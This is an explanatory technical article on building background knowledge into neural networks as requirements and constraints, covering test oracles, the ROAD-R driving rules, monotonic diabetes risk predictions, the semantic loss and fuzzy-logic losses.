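# Constraining neural networks with background knowledge and testing them against it

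## What background knowledge is and why networks break it

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Constraining it with background knowledge means making it produce outputs consistent with facts already known about the problem before training. For example, a traffic light is never red and green at once, and a patient's chance of falling ill within six years cannot be lower than the chance within five. A network that learns from examples alone may do its task very well and still produce outputs that anyone in the field would immediately reject. Researchers have worked on this since about 1990, under names that include learning from hints and informed machine learning. Where the knowledge takes the form of logical rules, the work is also called neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning.

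### From an input to a score

A network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For a street-scene detector, the input is the brightness of every pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curved function. The units of the next layer do the same with the first layer's results, and so on. The last layer has one unit for each label the detector can give, and a final function maps that unit's sum to a score between 0 and 1. The program outputs every label whose score is above a threshold, often 0.5.

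Suppose the detector looks at one traffic light and gives "red" a score of 0.8 and "green" a score of 0.6. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5, so it outputs both labels, breaking the rule that a light is never both. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) shows a detector trained on driving videos that labelled a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. This can happen because each label has its own final weights and its own comparison with the threshold. The labels share the earlier layers, but no step checks the two together. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fix the first example but not an image with scores of 0.9 and 0.75.

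### What training rewards

The weights usually start out as random numbers. Training adjusts them with the help of labelled examples, that is, inputs for which someone has supplied the correct answer, and a loss function, which measures how far the network's answers lie from the correct ones. For N examples with inputs xₙ and correct answers yₙ, a common loss is the average squared error

(1/N) Σ (g(xₙ) − yₙ)²

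where g is the function that the network computes with its present weights. The training program works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Dash, Chitlangia and colleagues (2022), in *A review of some techniques for inclusion of domain-knowledge*, reduce the whole procedure to a few ingredients: the data, the network's structure, its parameters (the weights) and the loss. A rule about traffic lights appears in none of these unless somebody puts it there.

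If the light is red, the correct scores are 1 for "red" and 0 for "green". The scores 0.8 and 0.6 then have a squared error of (0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. The scores 0.4 and 0.2 have a squared error of 0.36 + 0.04, which is also 0.40. The first pair makes the light both red and green, which is impossible, while the second gives it no colour, which is wrong but does not break the rule. Because the loss is the same for both, training does not favour either pair.

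A low average error limits how often a detector can break this rule. At least one of the colours is truly absent, so a detector that outputs both has a score above 0.5 where the correct answer is 0, which gives a squared error above 0.25. If the error, summed over the labels, averages 0.01 per image, fewer than 4% of the images can break the rule. In a million frames, that could still be nearly 40,000, and the average doesn't show which ones they are. The limit also holds only for images like those used to measure the error. Giunchiglia and colleagues recount that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a common data set used chest scans of children as the healthy comparison group, and models meant to detect Covid-19 learned instead to tell adults from children.

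Other rules don't have even this limit. A rule that compares two outputs can fail whenever the true difference between them is smaller than the model's errors, however small those errors are. For example, a patient's true risk of a disease might be 2.0% within five years and 2.1% within six, while a model predicts 2.1% and 2.0%. Each prediction is off by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to matter, but together they wrongly put the six-year risk below the five-year risk.

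### Diabetes risk over ten years

Giunchiglia and colleagues studied, among other questions, how often this happens with real patients. The chance of developing diabetes within six years includes the chance of developing it within five, so the predicted risk must not fall as the time horizon lengthens. Their cohort came from UK Biobank, an observational study that enrolled around 500,000 people at 22 centres in England, Wales and Scotland between 2006 and 2010. They kept participants who were 40 or older at enrolment and had no diagnosis or history of diabetes. They trained models to predict each person's risk at ten horizons, from one year to ten, using the same 18 features as an existing risk score called QDiabetes, and averaged the results over five random initialisations.

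They compared logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability; random forests, which average many decision trees; XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones; and neural networks. With logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of patients received predictions that fell at least once as the horizon lengthened, compared with over 99% with XGBoost and neural networks.

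The second figure is less strange given that ten horizons make nine steps from one year to the next, and a fall in predicted risk at any of them is enough. If falls at different steps were independent, which they surely are not entirely, a 2.5% chance at each step would give about 20% of patients at least one fall, and a 40% chance would give 99%. Fitting each horizon separately introduces small errors, which can outweigh the slight rise in true risk from year to year. For the two patients whose predictions the paper plots, the risks are a few per cent at most.

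More accurate models did not break the rule less often. The random forests had the fewest violations but were the weakest of the four by the usual measure, the area under the receiver operating curve at the five-year horizon. This measure is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who goes on to develop diabetes above a randomly chosen patient who does not. It compares different patients at one horizon, whereas the rule compares different horizons for one patient, so a model can rank patients well and still break the rule often. These results show that how often a model breaks the rule cannot be inferred from its accuracy, although four kinds of model on one cohort are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general.

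A fall of a hundredth of a percentage point also counts the same as a fall of five points. In the 2023 preprint, Giunchiglia and colleagues conceded that the direct real-world impact "is likely limited for this particular example", though the journal version omits this sentence. The concession seems right, because few treatment decisions would depend on such a reversal, and methods for building a risk curve that never falls already existed. The example is better evidence that ordinary training can fail to teach a basic rule than that patients are in danger. The rule follows from the definition of risk and every statistician knows it, yet two of the four kinds of model broke it for nearly everyone.

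### Requirements and test oracles

The study could count failures because its authors had written down what a failure is. Much of what experts know is never written down that explicitly. According to Dash and colleagues, background knowledge has no accepted definition beyond "information about the problem", and the term covers taxonomies, rules of thumb, probability distributions and causal connections. A workable definition of *background knowledge* is what people know about a problem before training and can state apart from the training examples. It becomes a *requirement* once someone has stated it precisely enough for a program to check an output against it. For example, the background knowledge that "risks should develop sensibly over time" can be turned into the requirement that "the n-year risk is never below the m-year risk when n is greater than m".

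A *constraint* is a requirement in the mathematical or logical form applied to a network, such as ¬(red ∧ green), meaning "not both red and green". *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) defines a learning problem with constraints as the inputs and outputs with their possible values, a finite set of examples, and a finite set of constraints that limit which outputs can meaningfully go with an input. Ordinary training has only the first two. In an image classifier, the constraints might be that every shark is a fish and that no shark is a trout.

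An output that satisfies every requirement is *admissible*, and the *violation rate* is the share of outputs that break at least one. Admissible outputs can still be quite wrong. For example, a useless model that gives every patient a 5% risk at every horizon has a violation rate of zero. A constraint is *soft* if training rewards the network for satisfying it but doesn't guarantee that it will, and *hard* if the system's construction guarantees that every output satisfies it, even for inputs unlike anything in the training data.

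Requirements matter for testing as well as for training. To test a program, one runs it on a chosen input and decides whether the result is acceptable. Whatever makes that decision is the *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define an oracle as a function that takes a record of inputs and responses and returns true or false, but may be undefined for some records. For a program that squares its input i, the oracle is the check that the output equals i². The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour without such a check. The problem is acute for neural networks because people mostly train them for tasks whose correct answer they cannot write as a formula.

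Without a stated requirement, a network can be scored but cannot fail a test. Comparing its outputs with a labelled test set might give an accuracy of 94%, but some errors are expected, so no single error in the other 6% counts as a defect, and outputs for unlabelled inputs cannot be judged. Ordinary programs crash when something goes badly wrong, and Barr and colleagues count crash detection as an implicit oracle. It is of little use here because a network will usually return well-formed numbers for any image. With the traffic-light requirement, a single red-and-green output is a failure whatever the accuracy, and a program can find it in unlabelled footage.

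A minimum accuracy is also a requirement, but it applies to an average and doesn't determine whether any particular output is acceptable. Giunchiglia and colleagues complain that the published development processes for large machine-learning projects either leave requirements out or include only a minimum accuracy, a minimum amount of data, or goals such as robustness that are worded too vaguely to check. They want developers to write formal requirements before collecting any data, though they accept that developers will not know all the requirements at the start and will have to revise some along the way.

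When a true requirement serves as an oracle, a rejection establishes an error, but an acceptance establishes very little. Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, and sound if it accepts only correct behaviour. If the traffic-light rule is true, it is complete, because no correct output breaks it. It is far from sound, because it accepts "green" for a red light. The rule itself would be wrong for an image of a faulty signal showing both colours.

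The oracle problem is still open. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) calls it a major bottleneck in automated testing and examines whether language models can write oracles from requirements in plain English. Language models also write many oracles that are not based on any requirement. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of 83 studies, warns that an oracle based only on a language model's own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) adds more generally that every test run relies on the oracle without testing it. Test runs don't test a written requirement either, but people can read it and dispute it.

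### Early methods and the four points of entry

The same test can be used to check a network's outputs against a rule and to train the network to follow it. Abu-Mostafa (1992), in *A Method for Learning from Hints*, defined a hint as a known property of the function that the network is to learn. The property needs only a "litmus test" that the true function passes and that can be applied to other functions. He then turned each test into an error to minimise. For a hint that one output should not exceed another, the error is zero when the two are in the right order and the square of their difference when they are not. Computing this error requires pairs of inputs but no labels. Training reduces the errors on all the hints together, with the labelled examples treated as one more hint.

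In Abu-Mostafa's framework, a function with no error at all has no error on any hint, so a perfect network would follow every rule without being taught the rules. But he notes that exact learning is seldom achievable, so this guarantee rarely applies. Many functions also satisfy all the hints and are still wrong. He wrote that building a property directly into the model, where feasible, gives the full benefit of the hint, and he did not claim that his own method was better. *Hints* (1995), a later review of the approach, illustrates it with forecasts of foreign-exchange markets, where the data are very noisy.

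Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, started from rules and used examples to correct them. Their system, KBANN, turned "if these facts hold, then conclude this" rules into a network with the same structure. Supporting facts became input units, intermediate conclusions became units in the middle layers, and final conclusions became output units. KBANN then added spare units, slightly perturbed all the weights and trained the network on examples. One early task was to recognise stretches of DNA that matter for gene expression, for which biologists had roughly correct rules. The trained network was not guaranteed to follow the rules, because training could overwrite them, and according to Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz it often did.

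Knowledge can enter a network at four places. Dash and colleagues organise their review around the first three, and the survey by Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz includes methods of the fourth kind.

- **Data:** developers can correct or remove training examples that break a requirement, or add input features that express what they know.
- **Architecture:** they can choose the network's units and connections to match the knowledge, as KBANN did.
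- **Training loss:** they can add a penalty that grows as the outputs depart from a constraint, as Abu-Mostafa did.
- **Output:** they can attach a *constraint layer*, a final computation that turns any output of the network into an admissible one.

Changing the data or the loss can only produce soft constraints, because the trained network may still break the rule on some input. A constraint layer produces hard constraints, and architecture can produce either kind, depending on whether training can undo what the designer built in.

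## Writing the requirements and auditing an ordinary network

Someone has to write knowledge down before it can enter a network at any of these four places. Developers first collect rules from people who know the problem and choose a language for them that a program can read. They then check the rules against one another and against the labels of the training examples. Finally, they train a network without the rules and count how often it breaks them. If it hardly ever does, enforcing the rules may not be worth the effort.

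### Collecting rules from experts

When the outputs are labels, the questions to ask experts come from the list of labels: whether two labels can both be true of one object, what a given kind of object can do, and which kinds of object can perform a given action. The experts' answers turn into rules almost word for word.

Requirements that experts leave out because they seem too obvious to mention are harder to collect. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, wrote rules in plain English for 18 tasks, each in a short and a detailed version. In one task, a network reads two handwritten digits and outputs both digits and their sum. The short version only requires the sum to equal the first digit plus the second. The detailed version also requires each digit to have exactly one value from 0 to 9, and the sum exactly one value from 0 to 18. Without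 those additions, it is unclear whether an output that makes the first digit both a 3 and a 5 breaks any rule. Two authors independently wrote every description, compared their versions clause by clause and settled each difference. This precaution would be useful for experts in any field.

### Four languages for rules

*Propositional logic* joins yes-or-no statements with "and", "or" and "not". The traffic-light rule becomes ¬red ∨ ¬green ("not red or not green"). A finite list of labels has finitely many combinations, so a program can in principle answer any question about such rules. But propositional logic has no numbers, so it cannot express that a six-year risk must be at least as high as a five-year risk.

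*Linear inequalities* compare weighted sums of numbers. If r₅ and r₆ are the two predicted risks, the rule is r₆ − r₅ ≥ 0. Linear inequalities cannot express rules that multiply or divide one output by another. For example, if a network predicts weight, height and body-mass index, the rule relating them needs a more expressive language, because body-mass index is weight divided by the square of height.

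*First-order logic* adds "for all", "there exists" and relations between several objects. In their survey of logical constraints, Giunchiglia and colleagues describe work by Pasquale Minervini and Sebastian Riedel on networks that predict whether one sentence contradicts another. The rule is that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first: ∀x ∀y (contradicts(x, y) → contradicts(y, x)). No single output can break this rule, so a test has to run the network on the same two sentences in both orders and compare the answers. The rule that every shark is a fish can also be written in first-order logic, as ∀x (shark(x) → fish(x)), but the propositional rule shark → fish is enough because it concerns one image at a time.

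*Temporal logic* adds words such as "always" and "next", for outputs that form a sequence. The formula "always ¬(green ∧ next red)" means that a traffic light never goes from green in one video frame to red in the next. This rule holds for lights that show amber between green and red.

Rules written in a more expressive language are harder to enforce. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia and colleagues list methods that guarantee a network will satisfy propositional rules and linear inequalities, but say that methods for first-order rules, and for networks that produce their output step by step, could not yet give such guarantees. It therefore makes sense to write each rule in the simplest language that can express it.

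In any of these languages, a rule becomes harder to check once it mentions the input. *RBT4DNN* (2025), a paper on testing networks against requirements, gives the example of a rule that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Checking for acceleration is simple, because the network outputs an acceleration and a program can check that it is not above zero. Checking for the other vehicle is harder, because the network receives only pixels and nobody knows how to write "a vehicle in the same lane" as a formula over pixel values. Rules about outputs alone avoid this difficulty, which is one reason most of the recent work in the survey uses them.

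### Checking the rules against one another

A set of rules is consistent if at least one output satisfies them all. For propositional rules, a program called a satisfiability solver can decide this by searching for a combination of true and false values that makes all the rules true.

The same solver can find redundant rules, which the other rules already imply. The developer replaces a rule with its negation and runs the solver again. If no solution exists, the rule is redundant. For example, "every shark is an animal" is redundant alongside "every shark is a fish" and "every fish is an animal", because no output can obey those two rules and still include a shark that is not an animal. Redundant rules do not change which outputs are allowed, but they lengthen the list that people must review and can cause one mistake to be counted several times.

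Rules can be consistent and still prevent a network from ever predicting a particular label. Suppose one expert says that every emergency vehicle is a car, and another says that none is. The solver finds no conflict, because an output with no emergency vehicle satisfies both rules, but a network bound by both could never report an emergency vehicle. To catch this, the developer can take each label in turn, add a temporary rule that it is present ("there is an emergency vehicle"), and run the solver again.

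### ROAD-R: 243 rules for road scenes

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) carried out the whole procedure on driving videos. They started from *ROAD*, which contains 22 videos of about eight minutes each from the Oxford RobotCar Dataset. Annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights in the frames and given each box a subset of 41 labels. Ten labels name the agent, such as "pedestrian" or "bus", 19 give its action or, for a traffic light, its colour, and 12 give its location.

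The team wrote an initial set of rules by hand, removed every rule that the others implied, and kept only the rules that held for every label in the data set. This last step also shows that the rules are consistent, since any labelled box is an example of an output that satisfies all of them. The team used a solver called RELSAT to check the remaining rules for redundancy.

Of the 243 rules that remained, 214 each forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on one light. These rules exclude about a quarter of the 820 possible pairs. Another 27 require at least one of several labels whenever some other label is present. For example, anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist, and a car must be performing at least one action from a list. The last two rules require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location.

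With 41 labels there are 2⁴¹ possible combinations, or about 2.2 trillion. The rules admit 4,985,868 of them, roughly one in 441,000.

### Six detectors and the effect of the threshold

For the audit, Giunchiglia and colleagues trained six video models (C2D, I3D, RCN, RCLSTM, RCGRU and SlowFast), which differ mainly in how they combine information from successive frames. All six used the same object detector and learned from the labels alone. The team varied the score threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured the average number of rules broken per prediction, the share of rules broken at least once, and the violation rate.

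At every threshold, more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and at 0.9, 99% did. All six models labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. Two later sources, an interview with the lead author in Computer Vision News (2022) and *Machine Learning with Requirements*, give the minimum as 89%. As with the diabetes models, greater accuracy did not guarantee fewer violations. RCGRU detected road events better than C2D but broke more rules.

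A prediction can also break the rules by leaving something out, so this doesn't mean that nine in ten descriptions are nonsensical. Which kind of failure occurs depends on the threshold. In an invented example, a box has scores of 0.7 for "car", 0.6 for "in our lane", 0.4 for "braking" and 0.2 for "medium vehicle", the label for a van.

| Threshold | Labels in the output | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|
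| 0.1 | car, medium vehicle, in our lane, braking | a car cannot be a medium vehicle |
| 0.3 | car, in our lane, braking | none |
| 0.5 | car, in our lane | a car must be doing something |
| 0.65 | car | a car must be doing something; it must have a location |
| 0.8 | none | there must be an agent; there must be a location |

At a threshold of 0, a model outputs all 41 labels for every box and breaks all 214 rules that forbid pairs of labels. At a threshold of 1, it outputs no labels and breaks the two rules against omissions. The violation rate is 100% in both cases. Raising the threshold reduces contradictions but increases omissions.

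Most predictions in the experiment broke about two rules, and an empty prediction breaks exactly two. Object detectors also propose many boxes in which no label scores highly. A large part of the 90% is therefore probably empty or nearly empty predictions, though none of the three measures separates omissions from contradictions. The difference matters because software that controls a car can ignore a box with no labels if there is nothing in it, but it cannot safely interpret a light labelled both red and green. A box with no labels around a pedestrian is worse still. An audit should report the rate for each rule or type of rule, at the threshold at which the system will run.

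### How much the rules improved detection

Giunchiglia and colleagues then used the rules to penalise violations in the training loss and to correct inadmissible predictions in a final step. They measured accuracy by frame mean average precision, or f-mAP. This measure ranks each label's detections by score, summarises how many are right as one moves down the ranking, and averages the results over the labels. A detection counts as right only if its box overlaps the true box enough, usually by at least 0.5, meaning that the area common to both boxes is at least half of the area they cover together.

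RCGRU with both additions gave the best result. Its f-mAP rose from 30.78 to 31.81, and from 15.98 to 17.27 at the stricter overlap threshold of 0.75. Nearly all of this gain came from the loss penalty, which alone brought RCGRU to 31.78 and 17.26. The correction step alone left it at 30.78 and 16.03. However, the penalty did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke the rules, while the correction step removed every violation.

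The correction method also mattered. Changing as few labels as possible lowered the f-mAP of all six models at both overlaps. When the correction accounted for how reliable the model was on each label, the f-mAP never fell.

The other models had similarly small gains. At the looser overlap, the best constrained version of each model beat the ordinary one by between 0.19 and 1.38 points. The team tried nine constrained versions of each model, reported each version at its best penalty weight or threshold, and gave a single figure with no spread over repeated training runs, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Several versions also did worse than the ordinary model, including one version of RCGRU with both additions, which fell to 29.83. The safest conclusion is that 243 rules could remove every violation without reducing accuracy, and might increase it slightly.

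### Rules that are false, missing or in dispute

The team left out the rule "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people often cross elsewhere. The rule is about how people ought to behave, so expressing it properly would have required a logic with modal operators, such as one for "ought to". As a hard constraint it would have been dangerous, because the detector could not have given the correct labels to a person crossing elsewhere. Giunchiglia and colleagues recount in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that in March 2018 a test vehicle developed by Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any marked crossing.

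Some other true rules were missing because of labelling errors. Nothing can move towards the camera and away from it at the same time, but some boxes in ROAD carry both labels by mistake. The team dropped the rule, partly to keep the rules consistent with the data and partly to keep the data set compatible with earlier work. As a result, the requirements allow a car to be both approaching and receding. *Machine Learning with Requirements* notes that the data also contain vehicles labelled as both incoming and outgoing, and calls it odd to train a model on data known to be wrong and then correct the outputs that match those data. Fixing the errors need not take much work, because checking the labels against the rule finds the boxes that need review.

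Researchers who reuse the data face the same disagreements between rules and labels. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) tests whether small changes to an image make a network break rules it had previously kept, and uses only frames that obey the rules. This selection suits the question but excludes every frame where rule and label conflict.

Agreement with the labels doesn't prove that a rule is true. One of the 243 rules is that a red traffic light cannot also be amber. But the videos come from Oxford, and British traffic lights show red and amber together just before they turn green. ROAD defines each colour label as a light with that lamp lit, so the rule is false. It passed the check because no box in the data has both labels. The annotators presumably picked one colour for each light. A network with this rule as a hard constraint can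 never predict both labels for the same light.

The list also has one rule that allows only cyclists and several kinds of motor vehicle to brake, and another that forbids cyclists from braking. The "braking" label covers both slowing down, which a bicycle can do, and lit brake lights, which a bicycle normally doesn't have, so two experts who each had one half of the definition in mind could write these two rules. A solver finds no contradiction, because both rules hold in an output where no cyclist brakes. Only the test of temporarily adding labels, here "cyclist" and "braking" together, would show that the rules exclude this combination and prompt someone to ask whether they should.

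Missing rules usually do less damage than false ones. A missing rule allows some wrong outputs, but the network may still learn from the examples to avoid them. In their survey, Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a 1993 system by Justin Fletcher and Zoran Obradovic that added new units to a network built from rules and did well even when the rule base was severely incomplete. A false rule imposed as a hard constraint excludes correct outputs, and training cannot recover them. If experts still disagree about a rule after discussing it, a soft constraint is safer because evidence in the data can outweigh it.

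### Mining rules from data and drafting them with language models

Writing rules by hand takes experts' time, and researchers have long tried to automate it. One approach, constraint acquisition, infers rules from examples of allowed and forbidden outputs, or by asking a person whether a given output is allowed. *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples* (2026) replaces that person with a trained neural network, which labels examples as allowed or forbidden. A program called FastCA then uses the labels in an exhaustive search for constraints. Methods that process examples one after another tend to fail when the network mislabels some of them. The exhaustive search tolerates these errors, but it may become too slow for very large problems.

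Mining also has a weakness that a better search cannot fix. A program that looked for pairs of labels that never occur together in ROAD would find "a red light is never amber", and nothing in the dataset would contradict it. The program would also forbid any rare combination that happened not to occur in the dataset's 22 videos.

Language models can instead draft rules from written sources. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements from traffic law. Its authors reduced a Chinese collection of 5,897 traffic scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of features and worked out the correct requirements by hand for comparison. A language model that relied only on its training had notably low accuracy, so their system retrieves the relevant legal provisions and then reasons from them step by step.

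Bortolotti and colleagues provide more detailed error rates. They gave 11 openly available language models the plain-English rules for their 18 tasks, including ROAD-R, and asked them to draft formal versions. They compared the outputs each draft allows with those the correct rules allow. Precision is the share of outputs allowed by the draft that the correct rules also allow, so it falls when a draft is too loose. Recall is the share of outputs allowed by the correct rules that the draft also allows, so it falls when a draft is too strict.

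With detailed descriptions, the best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.84, and 7.8% of its drafts had syntax errors. The weakest by precision, gemma3-27b, had a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 0.16, with syntax errors in 56% of its drafts. The difficulty of the problem mattered just as much. gpt-oss-120b had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.98 on a collection of logic puzzles, but 0.34 and 0.40 on a set of much larger combinatorial problems. On the team's own 18 tasks, drafts were better on average when the description listed every rule. Drafts for those tasks were also better when written as Python code for a constraint library than as a plain logical formula, but the plain formula did best on the logic puzzles.

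The team also trained networks with the drafted rules as hard constraints, using the most successful format and prompt. In that setting, gpt-oss-120b produced usable rules for all 18 tasks, and for 16 of them the rules allowed exactly the right outputs. Two smaller models failed to produce usable rules for six and seven tasks respectively. For ROAD-R, the draft by gpt-oss-120b allowed 3% more label combinations than the experts' rules, and the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall of its predicted labels, fell by 0.09 from 0.31. The draft may not be the cause, because the F1 score fell by the same amount on a task about shapes and colours where the drafted rules were equivalent to the correct ones. Differences of this size can therefore arise from training alone.

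Draft rules that were too loose did little harm. In a task about finding the shortest path across a game map, two models wrote rules that admitted 75% too many outputs, and F1 fell by at most 0.03. One draft for a simpler version of the shapes task was so strict that it admitted only 2% of the correct outputs, and F1 fell by 0.11. Overly strict drafts are also easier to catch, because a program can run every labelled example through them and list the correct answers they reject. This test can't detect rules that are too loose.

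Based on these results, language models look useful for translating rules, but it is unclear whether they can supply them. The models received the full list of variables and their meanings, along with a description that two people had already reconciled, so most of the work of eliciting the rules was already done. The 243 rules of ROAD-R had also been public for years, so some of the models may have seen them in training. However, the team tested only open-weight models, the largest with 117 billion parameters, and stronger systems may well make fewer mistakes.

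### Requirements at every stage of development

Developers usually collect data, then design, train, test and deploy a model. If they consider formal requirements at all, it is during testing. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia and colleagues propose writing the requirements first and using them at every later stage. Their diagram is a pyramid with the requirements at the top and an arrow from them to each stage.

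During data collection, the requirements determine what the data must cover, and an annotation tool can offer only admissible combinations of labels or automatically correct inadmissible ones. During design and training, developers build the requirements into the network's structure and the loss, which means training can also use unlabelled examples. Testers then check each requirement. If the network fails one, they either revise the requirement or have another part of the system handle the case. After deployment, operators can monitor the requirements as the incoming data change.

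If the model behaves unexpectedly, the developers also go back through the earlier steps, checking first whether the requirements were right, then whether the data were representative, and so on.

The drawbacks are harder to estimate. Requirements can conflict. A complex model may predict better but be harder to explain or verify, and a fairness requirement may lower accuracy. Someone then has to decide explicitly which matters more, which a process based on accuracy alone does not require. The ROAD-R team called the effort of writing 243 rules negligible beside that of annotating 22 videos. That is plausible for short rules about familiar objects, but they gave no hours, and rules in medicine or law would take longer to agree on. The paper states as a belief that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in many cases. It bases this on experience with ordinary software, where late corrections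 are known to be expensive, and does not compare projects run with and without written requirements.

Using the rules during annotation could also hide errors in the rules, a risk the proposal does not discuss. An annotation tool that enforced the ROAD-R rules would not let annotators label a traffic light both red and amber, although British lights show both together before turning green. The labels would then agree perfectly with a false rule, and no later check against them could expose the error. Annotators need a way to record what they see even when a rule forbids it, and someone needs to read those exceptions before deciding whether the rule or the label is wrong.

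## Adding the requirements to the training loss

Developers who find that a network breaks their rules can add a penalty for violations to the training loss. The network keeps its structure, and once trained it runs as fast as before. But a rule is either true or false, and training needs a quantity that changes gradually.

### Why a true-or-false rule gives no direction

In the traffic light example, the detector gives "red" a score of 0.8 and "green" a score of 0.6, so at a threshold of 0.5 it outputs both labels. Suppose the penalty is 1 when an output breaks the rule and 0 when it doesn't. Lowering the green score from 0.60 to 0.59 leaves the penalty at 1, as does any other small change, because the penalty drops only when a score crosses the threshold. The penalty's gradient, the rate at which it changes with each score, is therefore zero, so the penalty doesn't move any weight during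 training.

The solution is to apply the rule to the scores themselves and measure how closely they satisfy it. We can treat the scores as probabilities or as degrees of truth.

### The semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, read each score as the probability that its label is true and treat the labels as independent. The light then has four possible descriptions:

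- red and green: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- red only: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- green only: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12
- neither: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The last three obey the rule "not both", so the rule holds with probability 0.52. The *semantic loss* is minus the logarithm of this probability, here −ln 0.52 = 0.65. It is zero when the rule is certain to hold and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Writing r and g for the two scores, the loss is L = −ln(1 − rg), and its gradients are

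∂L/∂r = g / (1 − rg) = 0.6 / 0.52 = 1.15

∂L/∂g = r / (1 − rg) = 0.8 / 0.52 = 1.54

Both gradients are positive, so training lowers both scores, and it lowers green faster because red has the higher score. If each score moves by a tenth of its gradient, red falls to 0.68 and green to 0.45, which is below the threshold. The probability that the rule holds rises to 0.69. In practice, training changes the weights that produce the scores, using the chain rule to calculate their gradients. The rule doesn't specify which colour the light actually is. If the light is green, this step goes in the wrong direction, and only labelled examples can correct it.

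For a rule α over any number of labels with scores pᵢ, the semantic loss is

L(α, p) = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pⱼ)

The sum runs over every combination of labels that satisfies α. For each one, the first product covers the true labels and the second covers the false ones. Two ways of writing the same rule give the same loss, and making a rule stricter never lowers it. If the rule states only that the light is red, the loss is −ln r, the cross-entropy commonly used for labelled examples. Xu and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, no other function meets their full list of such conditions.

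### Weighted model counting

Logicians call a combination that makes a rule true a model of the rule, and adding up the probabilities of the models is called *weighted model counting*. The sum has three terms for one traffic light, but for the 243 rules of ROAD-R, computing it directly would take almost five million terms for every box in every frame.

A program can often shorten the sum by first rewriting the rule as a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. The alternatives at each "or" must never be true together, and the parts joined by an "and" must share no labels. The program can then replace every "and" with multiplication and every "or" with addition. The formula "not red, or not green" does not qualify, because both halves are true when the light has neither colour. Adding their probabilities gives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which counts that case twice. The equivalent formula "not red, or red and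 not green" qualifies and gives the correct 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Once the circuit exists, computing the loss and its gradient takes time proportional to the circuit's size. For the rule that exactly one of n labels is true, the circuit reduces the computation from order n² to order n. For some rules, though, building an exact circuit is provably hard. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares several rule losses on four tasks but uses the semantic loss on only one, because listing the satisfying combinations was intractable for the other three.

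### Fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics avoid the counting. They give every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and compute the truth of a compound statement directly from the truth of its parts. The truth of "not a" is 1 − a. For "and" they use a *t-norm*, a function that gives the ordinary answer when one side is fully true or fully false, doesn't depend on the order of the parts, and never falls when one of them becomes truer. Three t-norms are common:

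- **Gödel:** min(a, b)
- **Łukasiewicz:** max(0, a + b − 1)
- **Product:** a × b

The matching versions of "or" are max(a, b), min(1, a + b) and a + b − ab. The loss is usually 1 minus the rule's truth value. The results for the traffic light are as follows.

| Method | Truth or probability of "not both" | Loss | Gradient on red | Gradient on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
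| Łukasiewicz | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Semantic loss | 0.52 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.54 |

Gödel logic changes only the score for green, the smaller of the two, while Łukasiewicz logic changes both scores equally. Product logic agrees with the exact probability here because each label occurs only once in the rule. The two differ when a label occurs twice. For example, "red or not red" is always true, so its exact probability is 1, but product logic gives it 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.84.

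As a result, fuzzy losses depend on how someone writes a rule. Xu and colleagues tried two reasonable fuzzy versions of "exactly one label is true". The first equaled 1 whatever the network's scores were. The second stayed within 0.01 of 1, and tuning did not make it useful for training.

The choice of t-norm also determines when the training signal disappears. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, note that product gradients can vanish when one value is near zero, that Gödel gradients reach only one value at a time, and that Łukasiewicz gradients are nonzero only when the sum of the values is high enough. For example, if two labels score 0.5 and 0.4, Łukasiewicz logic counts "not both" as completely true, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would output both.

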